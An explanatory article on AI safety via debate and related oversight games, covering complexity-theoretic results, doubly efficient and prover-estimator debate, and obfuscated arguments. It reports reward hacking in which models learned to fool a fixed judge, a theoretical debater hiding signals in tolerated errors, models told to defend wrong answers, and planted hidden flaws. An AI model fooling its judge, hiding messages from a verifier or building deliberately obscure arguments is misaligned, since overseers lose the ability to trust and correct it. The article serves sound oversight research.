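# Interaction games: using repeated adversarial exchange to train and audit AI systems

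## What an interaction game is and what it is meant to show

An interaction game is a rule-bound exchange in which an opponent, either a person or another AI model, challenges an AI system's answers or behaviour, and a judge or a known fact determines who won. Researchers use these games to train a system by rewarding it when it withstands the challenge, and to audit a system by seeing what a motivated opponent can uncover. No established protocol is called an "interaction game"; the term covers several designs that have their own names, such as debate, attacker-defender training and the auditing game.

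Most of these games respond to the problem of training a model with a scorer that can be wrong. Language models get much of their later training through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, a scorer gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. An automatic check can score a sum or a short computer program, but a research plan needs a person or another model to score it, and either can make mistakes. Training then strengthens whatever behavior exploits those mistakes, a failure called reward hacking. The problem grows once a model is better at the task than its scorer. Researchers usually call the search for a remedy "scalable oversight".

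*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the design that much of the later work builds on. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each agent plays to maximise its chance of winning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a more general definition, an "oversight protocol" with one or more provers, a verifier, a schedule that fixes who sends messages to whom, and a yes-or-no decision at the end. This definition fits any game with a verdict, but an audit that ends in a written finding needs a looser one.

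### The choices that fix a design

The designer of an interaction game has to decide who plays, who moves when, what each player sees, who or what decides the outcome, how to split the reward, and whether to train anything. The table lists these choices for three games. The first is the 2018 debate game. The second is a solution-and-critique game that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind and described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the scoring.) The third is an auditing game, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

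| Choice | Debate (2018) | Solution and critique (2026) | Auditing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Two agents, each with an answer | An answering model and a critic | A planting team and a searching team |
| Order of moves | Alternating statements | Solution, critique, sometimes a rebuttal | Planting, then search |
| What each sees | Everyone sees all statements; the agents may know more than the judge | Critic and judge see the visible solution; private reasoning stays hidden | Searchers see the model but do not know the flaw |
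| Who or what decides | A human judge | A weaker model that never changes | The planted flaw |
| Reward | One side's gain is the other's loss | Shares that add up to 1 | None required |
| Training | Both agents | One model, in both roles | Only beforehand, to plant the flaw |

Small changes in these settings, such as the order of moves, can alter the game a good deal. A critic that speaks after the answer can tailor its attack to it, whereas the answering model has to write something that will survive an attack it has not seen. Irving and colleagues foresaw that one position might have an advantage and suggested simultaneous statements, a pair of debates with the order swapped, or a points handicap like the one that compensates the second player in Go.

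Games can also differ in what players see of each other. In the DeepMind game, each player reasons in private and shows only its finished text. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each agent read the other's activations, the numerical states inside the network. Deliberate lies would then be trivial to discover, but the opposing agent would still have to refute them in front of the judge.

A win-or-lose payoff encourages a player who is behind to gamble on a misleading long shot, because losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. A graded score, *a* for one side and −*a* for the other, penalises a gamble that lowers the player's average score. Irving and colleagues reject rewarding both agents when both are honest, because nobody has an independent test of honesty and two agents with a shared interest could agree on a consistent lie. Designers with other aims do relax the opposition.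 *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) pits an attacking model against a defending one in a game where one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

### One game from start to finish

Suppose a model is asked how many positive divisors 360 has. It factors 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, multiplies the exponents and answers 6. The critic replies that this rule fails for 8, which is 2³. The rule gives 8 three divisors, but it has four: 1, 2, 4 and 8. The exponent of each prime in a divisor can also be zero, which adds one option per prime, so the count for 360 should be 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. A judge who could not have solved the problem unaided can still check the claim about 8.

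Kenton and colleagues scored exchanges like this on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge model votes eight times, independently, on whether the final answer is correct. The answering model's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes are in favour, the answering model gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The critic sees the question and the visible solution, and the judge also sees the critique. In a longer version, the answering model writes a rebuttal before the vote. The researchers have the reference answers but use them only to measure whether the judge was right, not to set the debate reward.

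Write *p*(*a*, *c*) for the chance that a single vote favours answer *a* after critique *c*. The expected value of *r* is then *p*(*a*, *c*). The critic gains by finding the critique that makes this as low as possible, so the answering model does best with the answer whose worst case is highest:

max over *a* of [ min over *c* of *p*(*a*, *c*) ]

Without the critic, the minimum disappears, and the answering model does best by giving whatever answer the judge likes most when nobody points out what is wrong with it. Debate researchers call this unopposed arrangement consultancy and use it as the comparison case. For example, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained consultants to persuade a judge with no opposing debater, to separate the effect of opposition from the effect of practice at persuasion.

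In the DeepMind game, one model plays both roles under different instructions and learns from both. This is self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, and it is convenient because the opponent improves as the player does. Play is meant to settle near an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Rewards that add up to 1 have the same equilibria as rewards that add up to 0, since subtracting a half from each player's reward doesn't change anyone's preferences. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of debate, both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

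*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) separates that hope into two claims: that training reaches an approximate equilibrium, and that play at that equilibrium is mostly honest. Either could fail without the other. For example, training might not reach an equilibrium because the model never tries some highly rewarded line of argument, so training can't reinforce it.

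The critic can lie and the game still works as designed, as long as the answering model's first responses are right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that accompanies the paper of the same title, that only these first responses are used in deployment. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues the case regardless of guilt.

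### Three kinds of repetition

People who call these games "repeated" can mean several turns in one exchange, many games during training, or successive audits of one system.

The turns in an exchange bring out facts that the judge lacks. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had stopped the exchange at any earlier point might have chosen wrongly without knowing the next fact. The agents follow one line of dispute until one of them has no useful reply, instead of listing every consideration about beaches and weather. Researchers can check whether the extra turns help by asking for the judge's opinion after each one. If that opinion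 still changes with every statement at the end, the debate has failed to converge.

During training, the agents play many separate games, and the model is adjusted along the way. An agent could in principle remember earlier rounds, but Irving and colleagues argue that this does not change optimal play when one side's gain is the other's loss. Skill does carry over between games, but it can decay. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again.

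Successive audits differ from repeated rounds of training. The opponent may be new each time, the developer may have changed the system between audits, for instance to repair a flaw that one of them found, and the system need not receive any reward. A long record of wins against a critic that trained alongside the model is therefore little evidence of how the model will fare against an unfamiliar opponent. Buhl and colleagues propose something between training and auditing. Their plan continues the debates after deployment, on the system's real answers and actions, and retrains the system on the results.

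### What a game can reveal

The divisors example concerns whether an answer is correct, but a verdict on correctness can miss other things a player is doing. Holland and colleagues show in a mathematical model of debate that a player can win on the stated question and still use its choice of wording for another purpose. Their debater reports a series of probabilities, the verifier tolerates small errors in them, and the debater uses those errors to signal information about an unrelated hidden variable. Each round leaks little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. So far this is a theoretical proof of concept, and it does not show how often trained models would do this.

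Other games test whether good behaviour holds under attack. The opponent tries to draw out a bad answer, for example by disguising a request for harmful instructions, rather than disputing an answer already given. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, the attacker and defender train at the same time, so each adapts to the other's current abilities. A good result applies only to the kinds of attack that the attacker could find.

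Auditors may instead want to know whether a model has a hidden behaviour at all. Ordinary testing gives only weak evidence of this. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a system that performs well on its training data but behaves unacceptably on some input once in use, and such a system can still have excellent average scores. An auditing game with a planted flaw lets investigators measure how well their methods work, because someone knows what they should have found.

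Finally, a game can measure how much effort a failure takes to find, in attempts, hours or money. This matters most when the opponent finds nothing, because that result means little without an account of how hard they looked. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a failure, 100 attempts will miss it about 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), and 300 attempts about 5 per cent of the time. This calculation is only a rough guide, since real attackers learn from their failures and their attempts are therefore not independent.

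### Why a weak judge might be enough

The games that use a judge are based on the assumption that judging an answer after an opponent has challenged it is easier than producing the answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, take the idea from the theory of computation, where it is easier to verify a solution than to find one. Debate also requires that, for the players, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They add that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Formal proofs exist for idealised judges, but a human judge may prefer a conclusion they already believed.

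Go illustrates why the assumption is plausible. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but if a second champion plays the best reply and the two finish the game, the novice can count the score. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, describes an equivalent process for arguments, in which the dispute moves to simpler and simpler factual claims until it reaches one that the judge can settle directly.

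One objection is that a judge good enough to referee could supervise the model directly, without an opponent. A commenter raised this with the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team under *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the institute's blog version of the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The sketch assumes that human judges reliably reward correct answers on the questions they see, and the commenter asked what debate adds given that assumption.

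Buhl, who posts as Marie_DB, concluded that debate probably widens the set of questions on which human input is good enough. She gave two reasons. First, a person can often evaluate a flaw they would never have spotted, and the opposing debater points it out. Second, in versions of debate that narrow as they go, the judge rules on only one small claim, and the debaters choose the claim that the whole dispute depends on.

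I̶n̶ ̶

the divisors example that reply works well for the claim about 8, and less well for the verdict. Kenton and colleagues instruct their judge to rule on the final answer and not on the reasoning, and a bad method can land on a right number. A judge who accepts the critic's point may still have to work out the answer alone, which is the very task that the game was supposed to spare it. The reply is strongest where the rules let a small claim decide the whole game.

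Brown-Cohen and Kenton give a different reason for not using the judge directly. A judge that assesses ordinary answers well may still fail on answers from a model trained to score highly with it. In every set-up they tried, a model trained on the judge's rewards without an opposing critic learned to fool the judge, and they suspect that strong optimisation would find the weak points of any fixed judge, however intelligent. A critic can expose some of those attempts, but its reward also comes from the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic won almost every game by exploiting the judge's preference for long text.

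## What can be proved about debate before a weak judge

Interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s, are a mathematical counterpart to a weak judge refereeing strong players. A powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, usually partly random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. A proof system must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept any true claim, and sound, meaning that the verifier will very probably reject a false claim whatever the prover does.

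Checking a matrix product is a simple case. Suppose a prover claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, two square tables of numbers with 1,000 rows each. Multiplying them by the school method takes a billion multiplications, while Freivalds' check takes about three million. The verifier picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is right, the two always agree, so completeness is perfect. If *C* is wrong, they differ at least half the time, so it passes five independent checks with probability at most 1/32.

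Theorems about debate give the same kind of guarantee for idealised players and an idealised judge. How far they apply to real players and judges depends on which of these idealisations fail.

### What perfect play can settle

Complexity theory sorts questions by the resources needed to answer them. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and theorists usually treat such methods as feasible. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a polynomial-time checker can confirm. For example, a filled-in grid is evidence that a sudoku has a solution. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a Go-like game with a limited number of turns. PSPACE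 contains all of NP, and most theorists expect it to be much larger, though nobody has proved this.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* that outputs yes or no, and worked out which questions perfect play could settle before it. A single unopposed player, Alice, can hand *H* a piece of evidence *x*. The right answer is then "yes" exactly when some *x* exists that *H* accepts, and this is the definition of NP. Now let Bob reply with a statement *y*, aiming for a "no". Alice can win on question *q* only if she has an *x* that survives every reply:

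there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = yes

Each extra statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. By a textbook theorem, every PSPACE question can be written as a formula of this alternating form with a polynomial number of turns. Alice has a winning strategy if the formula is true, and Bob has one if it is false. So every question in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right verdict when both debaters play perfectly.

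### Halving a calculation of 1,024 steps

A dispute over a long calculation illustrates why such a formula always exists. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a 1,024-step calculation. The judge knows the starting state and the rules but has time to check only one step.

Alice gives the result and the state of the calculation after step 512. Bob has to say which half contains the error. He picks the first half if he thinks the state she gave is wrong, and the second half otherwise. Alice then gives the state at the middle of that half, Bob picks again, and so on. After ten rounds one step is left, and the judge checks it.

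Suppose Alice's states are correct up to step 699 and wrong from step 700. Her state at 512 is correct, so Bob picks the second half. Her state at 768 is wrong, so he picks the stretch from 512 to 768. Her next eight midpoints are 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699, which leaves the step from 699 to 700.

Making up midpoints as she goes along doesn't help Alice. If she lies, Bob can always choose a stretch that begins with a correct state and ends with a wrong one, and in the last round that stretch is a single step that breaks the rules. If Alice is honest, every stretch Bob could choose is sound and the judge finds nothing wrong.

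A computer with *S* bits of memory has roughly 2^*S* possible states, so any calculation that finishes takes at most about that many steps, and about *S* halvings reduce it to a single step. Each halving adds one "there is" for Alice's midpoint and one "for every" for Bob's choice of half. Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the primes below a very large number. Alice gives the count for the whole range and for the first half, and Bob says which half is wrong. After repeated halvings, the judge only has to add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime.

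The weak point is that Bob must know the true state at each midpoint to choose the right half. He can redo 1,024 steps, but no real model could run a calculation of 2^100 steps to find Alice's error, even though the debate would need only 100 rounds. The theorem assumes both players have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

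The halving game also needs every step to have exactly one correct outcome. If a step depends on a judgement that careful people disagree on, Bob has no single true state at step 512 to compare with Alice's.

### Why human judgement calls for a second player

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE question, so the PSPACE result does not by itself explain why debate needs two players. But Shamir's method needs a full mathematical description of the calculation, so it fails when the calculation depends on a black box whose workings nobody can write down, such as human judgement. Debate still works because the players can narrow their dispute to a single query to the box, which the judge can make directly. Complexity theorists say that the debate result "relativises" and that Shamir's does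 not.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their version of debate around this black box and removed the need for unlimited computing. In what they call a doubly efficient debate, the honest player must be able to win in polynomial time, with not much more effort than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing. The verifier must do far less work than the honest player, and ideally the number of human judgements it needs should not grow with the length of the calculation.

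In this setup, the task is a set of instructions that can send yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this clause contradict clause 12?", to an "oracle". The players and the verifier can all query the oracle, but a player's query stands for the AI model's prediction of what a person would say. Only the verifier's queries go to real people, so only those use human time.

The motivating case is the review of a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Player A writes out its full review, including the answer to every query. Player B then names one step it claims is wrong. The verifier checks that step and the entries it depends on. If the step was a judgement, the verifier asks a person that one question, so the human workload is the same for a thousand steps as for a million. For a review of *T* steps, the honest player's work grows as *T* log *T*, while the verifier's grows only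 as *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of a query.

This protocol relies on cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a player that can't confer. With a language model, this can be done by deleting the earlier messages and asking again. Without cross-examination, the players go back to halving, and the number of human judgements stays constant, but the verifier's other work grows with the memory the calculation uses.

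Player B can find the error because B can redo all *T* steps. This is why the theorem's main restriction is that A must be able to write out its reasoning so that a person with enough patience could check all of it. A model may argue for a plan it produced itself if the argument meets this condition, but the condition excludes a model that recognises a good answer without being able to lay out the steps. If the full argument is too long for B to check, a dishonest player may succeed with an argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

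### When people disagree

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have player A state a probability for judgements on which people differ. In their example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on caffeine and learning that leaves out any study with a clear methodological flaw. A excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would agree it is flawed. If B objects, human raters judge the question, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. If B doesn't object, the two players jointly draw a random number that neither can control, and use it with A's probability to decide how the review continues.

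Small errors in A's probabilities could add up over a long review, so the theorem assumes a limit on how sensitive the final result is to them. If changing every probability by at most some small amount changes the chance of a "yes" by at most *K* times that amount, the number of human judgements grows as *K*², so it stays constant only if *K* does.

In the contract example, *K* can be very large. Suppose the contract passes only if a rater approves each of its 1,000 clauses, and every clause is certain of approval. If the chance of approval drops to 99.9 per cent per clause, the chance that the whole contract passes drops to about 37 per cent. *K* is then at least 632, and *K*² is about 400,000, so having someone read the contract would take less work. Putting each clause to several raters and taking the majority makes the result much less sensitive to small changes in the chance of approval.

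A constant number of samples can also be large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol's constants give about 20 million samples of human judgement for one disputed step. Proofs like this one rarely try to keep constants small, and the team's computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. The result describes how the number of samples grows, so it isn't an estimate of a labelling budget.

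Two assumptions about people and models remain. The first is that the players can predict human answers very accurately, which current training does not guarantee. The second is that the raters' answers define what is correct, so a perfectly played debate will reproduce any misconception that most raters share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

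### Doing without the second player

Debate also assumes two players of equal ability, at least one of whom is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic and ask when a single prover would be enough. They cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover system can efficiently verify every calculation that uses an oracle. For example, if a result depends on each of a million oracle answers, a verifier must check them all when there is no opponent to point out a wrong one.

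Chen and colleagues get around this in two special cases. In the first, the calculation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The prover lists every query and answer and sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the list, which stops the prover from changing an entry later. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that the listed answers lead to the claimed result. This proof doesn't show that the answers are genuine, so the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those queries to the oracle.

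With ε = 0.05, that means 40 queries, however long the list is. If more than 5 per cent of the answers are false, the probability that all 40 checks miss them is at most 0.95^40, or about 13 per cent, and repeating the procedure lowers it. If 5 per cent or fewer are false, the result is still right, because the calculation is robust to that many errors.

The fingerprint is secure only against a prover with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against an unlimited prover, but it takes more rounds and more work, especially when later queries depend on earlier answers.

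They argue that it is natural to require robustness when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that flips when a few of their answers change is not worth much, and a designer can add redundancy by rephrasing questions or polling several people. Requiring robustness works for conclusions drawn from many separate pieces of evidence, but less well for mathematical proofs, which a single bad step can ruin. If one clause in a 10,000-clause contract is disastrous, checking 40 clauses at random will find it 0.4 per cent of the time, whereas a competent opponent in a debate would point directly to it.

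In the second case, the calculation can be arbitrarily fragile, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial, a formula built from sums and products with limited powers. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its queries and another that encodes all the answers, and proves that together they give the claimed result. The verifier then picks a random point from a very large range and checks that the two match the oracle there. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable can agree at no more than *d* points, so a false set of answers would almost certainly fail this check, and one oracle query is enough.

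Chen and colleagues suggest a database as the oracle, since there is a standard way to turn one into such a polynomial. Someone must then be able to compute the polynomial at points that match no record. There is no known way to express human judgement as such a polynomial, and a person can't answer a query that isn't a meaningful question.

Both methods also require the verifier to have a description of the calculation, though the verifier may be too weak to carry it out. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem tasks that we don't know how to do ourselves. They have not yet tested how many realistic oversight tasks are robust.

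### A verifier who makes mistakes

In the theorems so far, human answers define the truth and the verifier is an algorithm that makes no errors. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes a person the verifier and allows that person to make errors when checking. A language model makes a claim that is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. The person runs one check per round, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. If the rounds run out first, the person rejects the claim.

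Two numbers describe each check. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check properly. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person does it properly. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so the chance that a false claim gets through is at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The person keeps a score that starts at 1, divides it by *q̄* after every pass, and accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the error rate they are willing to tolerate. If the claim is false, the score can't rise on average, just as a gambler's money can't in a fair or losing game. A gambler who starts such a game with £1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. So with δ = 0.05, the person accepts a false claim at most 5 per cent of the time, however the model adapts its answers.

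The person accepts a true claim with a probability of at least (*ac*)^*n* if the model gives an adequate answer with a probability of at least *a* in each round and *n* passes are enough for acceptance. Adding checks therefore gives more protection against false claims but also more chances to reject a true one.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any clashes. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each round. A schedule with one clash passes a correctly performed check 99 per cent of the time. If the organiser does 90 per cent of checks correctly, *q̄* is 0.991 and acceptance takes 332 passes, but the example allows only 20 rounds. An organiser who made no mistakes would still need 299 passes. The guaranteed chance that a good schedule survives 332 checks, 0.9^332, is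 practically zero.

The result is different with stronger checks. In another example, a person has a fixed amount of effort to spend on checking a matrix product. Doing the full multiplication once is an exact test, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the person gets it right only about 94 per cent of the time, so the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2 per cent. Five rounds of Freivalds' check lower this bound to 3.3 per cent, and a correct product still passes at least 91 per cent of the time. This advantage depends on how difficult each task is assumed to be. If the full multiplication is half as taxing as they assumed, it also meets the targets for rejecting wrong products and accepting correct ones.

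The number *c* is the hardest to justify when the reviewer is a real person. It has to hold in every round, even when the reviewer is tired or the model presents accurate information in a confusing layout, so an average success rate from a user study would not establish it. Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on people.

In simulations, one language model questioned another without the prescribed checks or the scoring rule, so the guarantees don't apply to them. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was told to defend a wrong answer to difficult science questions. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, and in 18 of 198 when Sonnet was also told that its judge was a smaller model. On a harder set of questions, with no instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25 per cent of its right ones.

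## Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

In the halving game, Bob exposes a false result because he knows the correct state at every midpoint. Without that knowledge, he may still be sure that Alice's conclusion is wrong, perhaps because he reached the right answer another way, but not know which half of her argument contains the mistake. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often create this situation on purpose in debates between people. They called it the obfuscated argument problem.

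Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion in 100 steps. All of them must hold for the argument to work, and exactly one is wrong. Every step looks equally sound to Bob. If he picks one at random for the judge to check, he has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the error. To have a 95 per cent chance, he needs the judge to check 95 of the 100 steps.

Now suppose that Alice's 100-step argument is correct and Bob is dishonest. He says there must be a mistake somewhere but he can't tell where. The judge sees much the same debate as before: a long argument, no error in any step checked so far, and a critic who puts the chance of an error at 1 per cent per step. That figure doesn't settle who is right, because the chance that the whole argument holds also depends on how the errors are related. It is about 37 per cent (0.99^100) if the steps fail independently, zero if exactly one step is always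 wrong, and 99 per cent if the steps only ever fail all together. Requiring Bob to find the error would reward obfuscation, but accepting his general doubt would mean rejecting long arguments that are correct.

### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false. She then argues that *A* is true, and that if *A* is true, so is *F*. Exactly one of these claims is wrong, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. She can split each claim again in the same way, using new statements. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which one.

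One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest player can claim that it has no prime factor below some number *X*, and none between *X* and its square root. Both players know that one of these claims is false, but a player who could always tell which could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range.

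Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would defeat debate, because the honest player could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so a failure to find one proves little. The physics questions in their experiments, which involved icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied, and nothing obvious distinguished these arguments from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long, and a single error could ruin them. Two of them had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a small claim to favour the honest side on it.

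The evidence is only suggestive, because Barnes and Christiano published example arguments without a success rate and hadn't systematically checked whether other physicists could find the flaws. An expert may also sense that an argument is suspicious without being able to convince a judge. For example, someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that an approach is needlessly messy, but that feeling comes from experience and has no short proof. A trained model could have the same difficulty justifying what it has learned from patterns in data.

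### Questioning a copy of the player

Debate researchers could already catch one kind of evasive argument through cross-examination. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019, introduced the technique, which the doubly efficient protocol later used.

Cross-examination prevents a player from changing what a word means halfway through. For example, there are eight primes below 20, but Alice says that there are nine, with five between 1 and 11 and four between 11 and 20. Whichever count Bob challenges, she says that "between" includes 11, and lists 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 for the first or 11, 13, 17 and 19 for the second. Each count is defensible alone, but together they count 11 twice. Bob can ask a copy of Alice, saved when she made the claims, which range 11 belongs to. The copy isn't told which count he will challenge, so it must either choose one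 meaning, which makes one of the counts wrong, or give answers that Bob can show to be inconsistent.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and Christiano used two substitutes in their experiments. Either a debater who got a surprising answer could go back and change earlier moves, or a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered the questions.

Cross-examination doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, because Alice never needs to change her story. She can commit to all 100 steps in advance and have every copy repeat them, and Bob still won't know which one is wrong. In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle questions beyond PSPACE, including those whose full argument is exponentially long, but only if the players have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic players, a judge can trust roughly the conclusions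 that the players could have fully checked themselves.

The doubly efficient protocol avoids the problem by making the players write out the whole argument. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that a person could check may be far too long to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. A debate that explores only part of a long argument needs another way to handle hidden flaws.

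### Giving odds instead of finding the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the error. He only has to give reasonable odds on each of Alice's claims, and she has to show that his odds are wrong. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
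2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, about right or too low. She then breaks the question into a few subclaims that together determine the answer.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. This fixes his odds on each subclaim and also implies a new probability for the question itself.
4. If the new probability differs from his old one in the direction that Alice named, she gains the difference and he loses it. If it moved the other way, she pays him.
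5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 on it. In the last round, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the relevant facts, and a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Suppose Bob gives a true claim a probability of 30 per cent, and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply 90 per cent for the claim, she gains 0.6 times the weight of that round. If they still imply 30 per cent, he must be wrong about at least one subclaim. Alice challenges that subclaim, then the subclaims beneath it, until he contradicts himself or a person rules against him. Later rounds carry more weight, so her gain from exposing a contradiction late still exceeds her earlier losses.

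The same rules remove the incentive to obfuscate. When Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 steps, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be wrong. He can then consistently give the conclusion a probability of zero and each step a probability of 99 per cent. Suppose Alice picks a step and says that 99 per cent is too low. She has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 0.01 because the step is correct, and a 1 per cent chance of losing 0.99 because it is wrong, so her average gain is zero.

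More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with not much more computing power can give odds that she can't reliably tell from the truth. Her average payoff against that Bob is limited by how often her original answers are correct. But an honest Alice can secure a minimum payoff against any Bob, as long as she can answer every subclaim herself and her argument is stable.

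### The 100-step argument under the new rules

Stability limits sensitivity, as *K* does in the doubly efficient protocol. It requires that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are distributed. An argument is more stable when ρ is smaller.

For an argument with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ has to be 100. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and exactly one step fails each time, the conclusion is always wrong, so its error rate is 100 times that of each step. A vote among studies is much more stable. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works. Changing the majority verdict means overturning a quarter of those favourable studies, so ρ is only 4.

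The designer must choose ρ in advance because it sets how much each round counts. Suppose the designer expects arguments like the drug example and sets ρ to 4, but Alice presents her 100 steps in a single round. The opening reward is then 1/4², or 0.0625, and the last round has a weight of 1. The table gives Alice's average payoff in three cases. In the last two, Bob gives the conclusion zero and each step 99 per cent.

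| | Correct argument, honest Bob | Correct argument, Bob claims a hidden error | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening reward | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency of Bob's odds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human ruling on one step | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Total | 0.0625 | 0.01 | 0 |

Bob does better by lying about the correct argument, since he loses 0.0625 if he is honest and 0.01 if he lies. The two arguments that looked alike to the judge now differ in payoff by 0.01, which equals the probability that a random check would have found the error, so the protocol hasn't made the long, fragile argument any easier to verify.

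Setting ρ to 100 makes honesty Bob's best strategy again, but it shrinks the opening reward to 1/10,000. For an argument of up to 128 steps, splitting it into pairs over seven rounds lowers ρ to 2 per round and guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of 1/256. This is also not much better than random checks.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe, because Bob can still hold a dishonest Alice to a low payoff. They suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keeping this kind of debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Programmers could make the argument for their code stable by supplying many tests, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. But if the designer makes an argument stable by counting votes among pieces of evidence, safety depends on those pieces being independent. The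 protocol doesn't check this, so ten studies that use the same faulty data would count as ten votes.

Bob's computing needs are another limitation. The proof's bound on them contains the factor 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve, so the bound is much lower with few subclaims, whereas stability is easier to achieve with many pieces of evidence. It is an upper bound, and a trained model might need less computation. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him uses the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it on questions whose answers are unknown.

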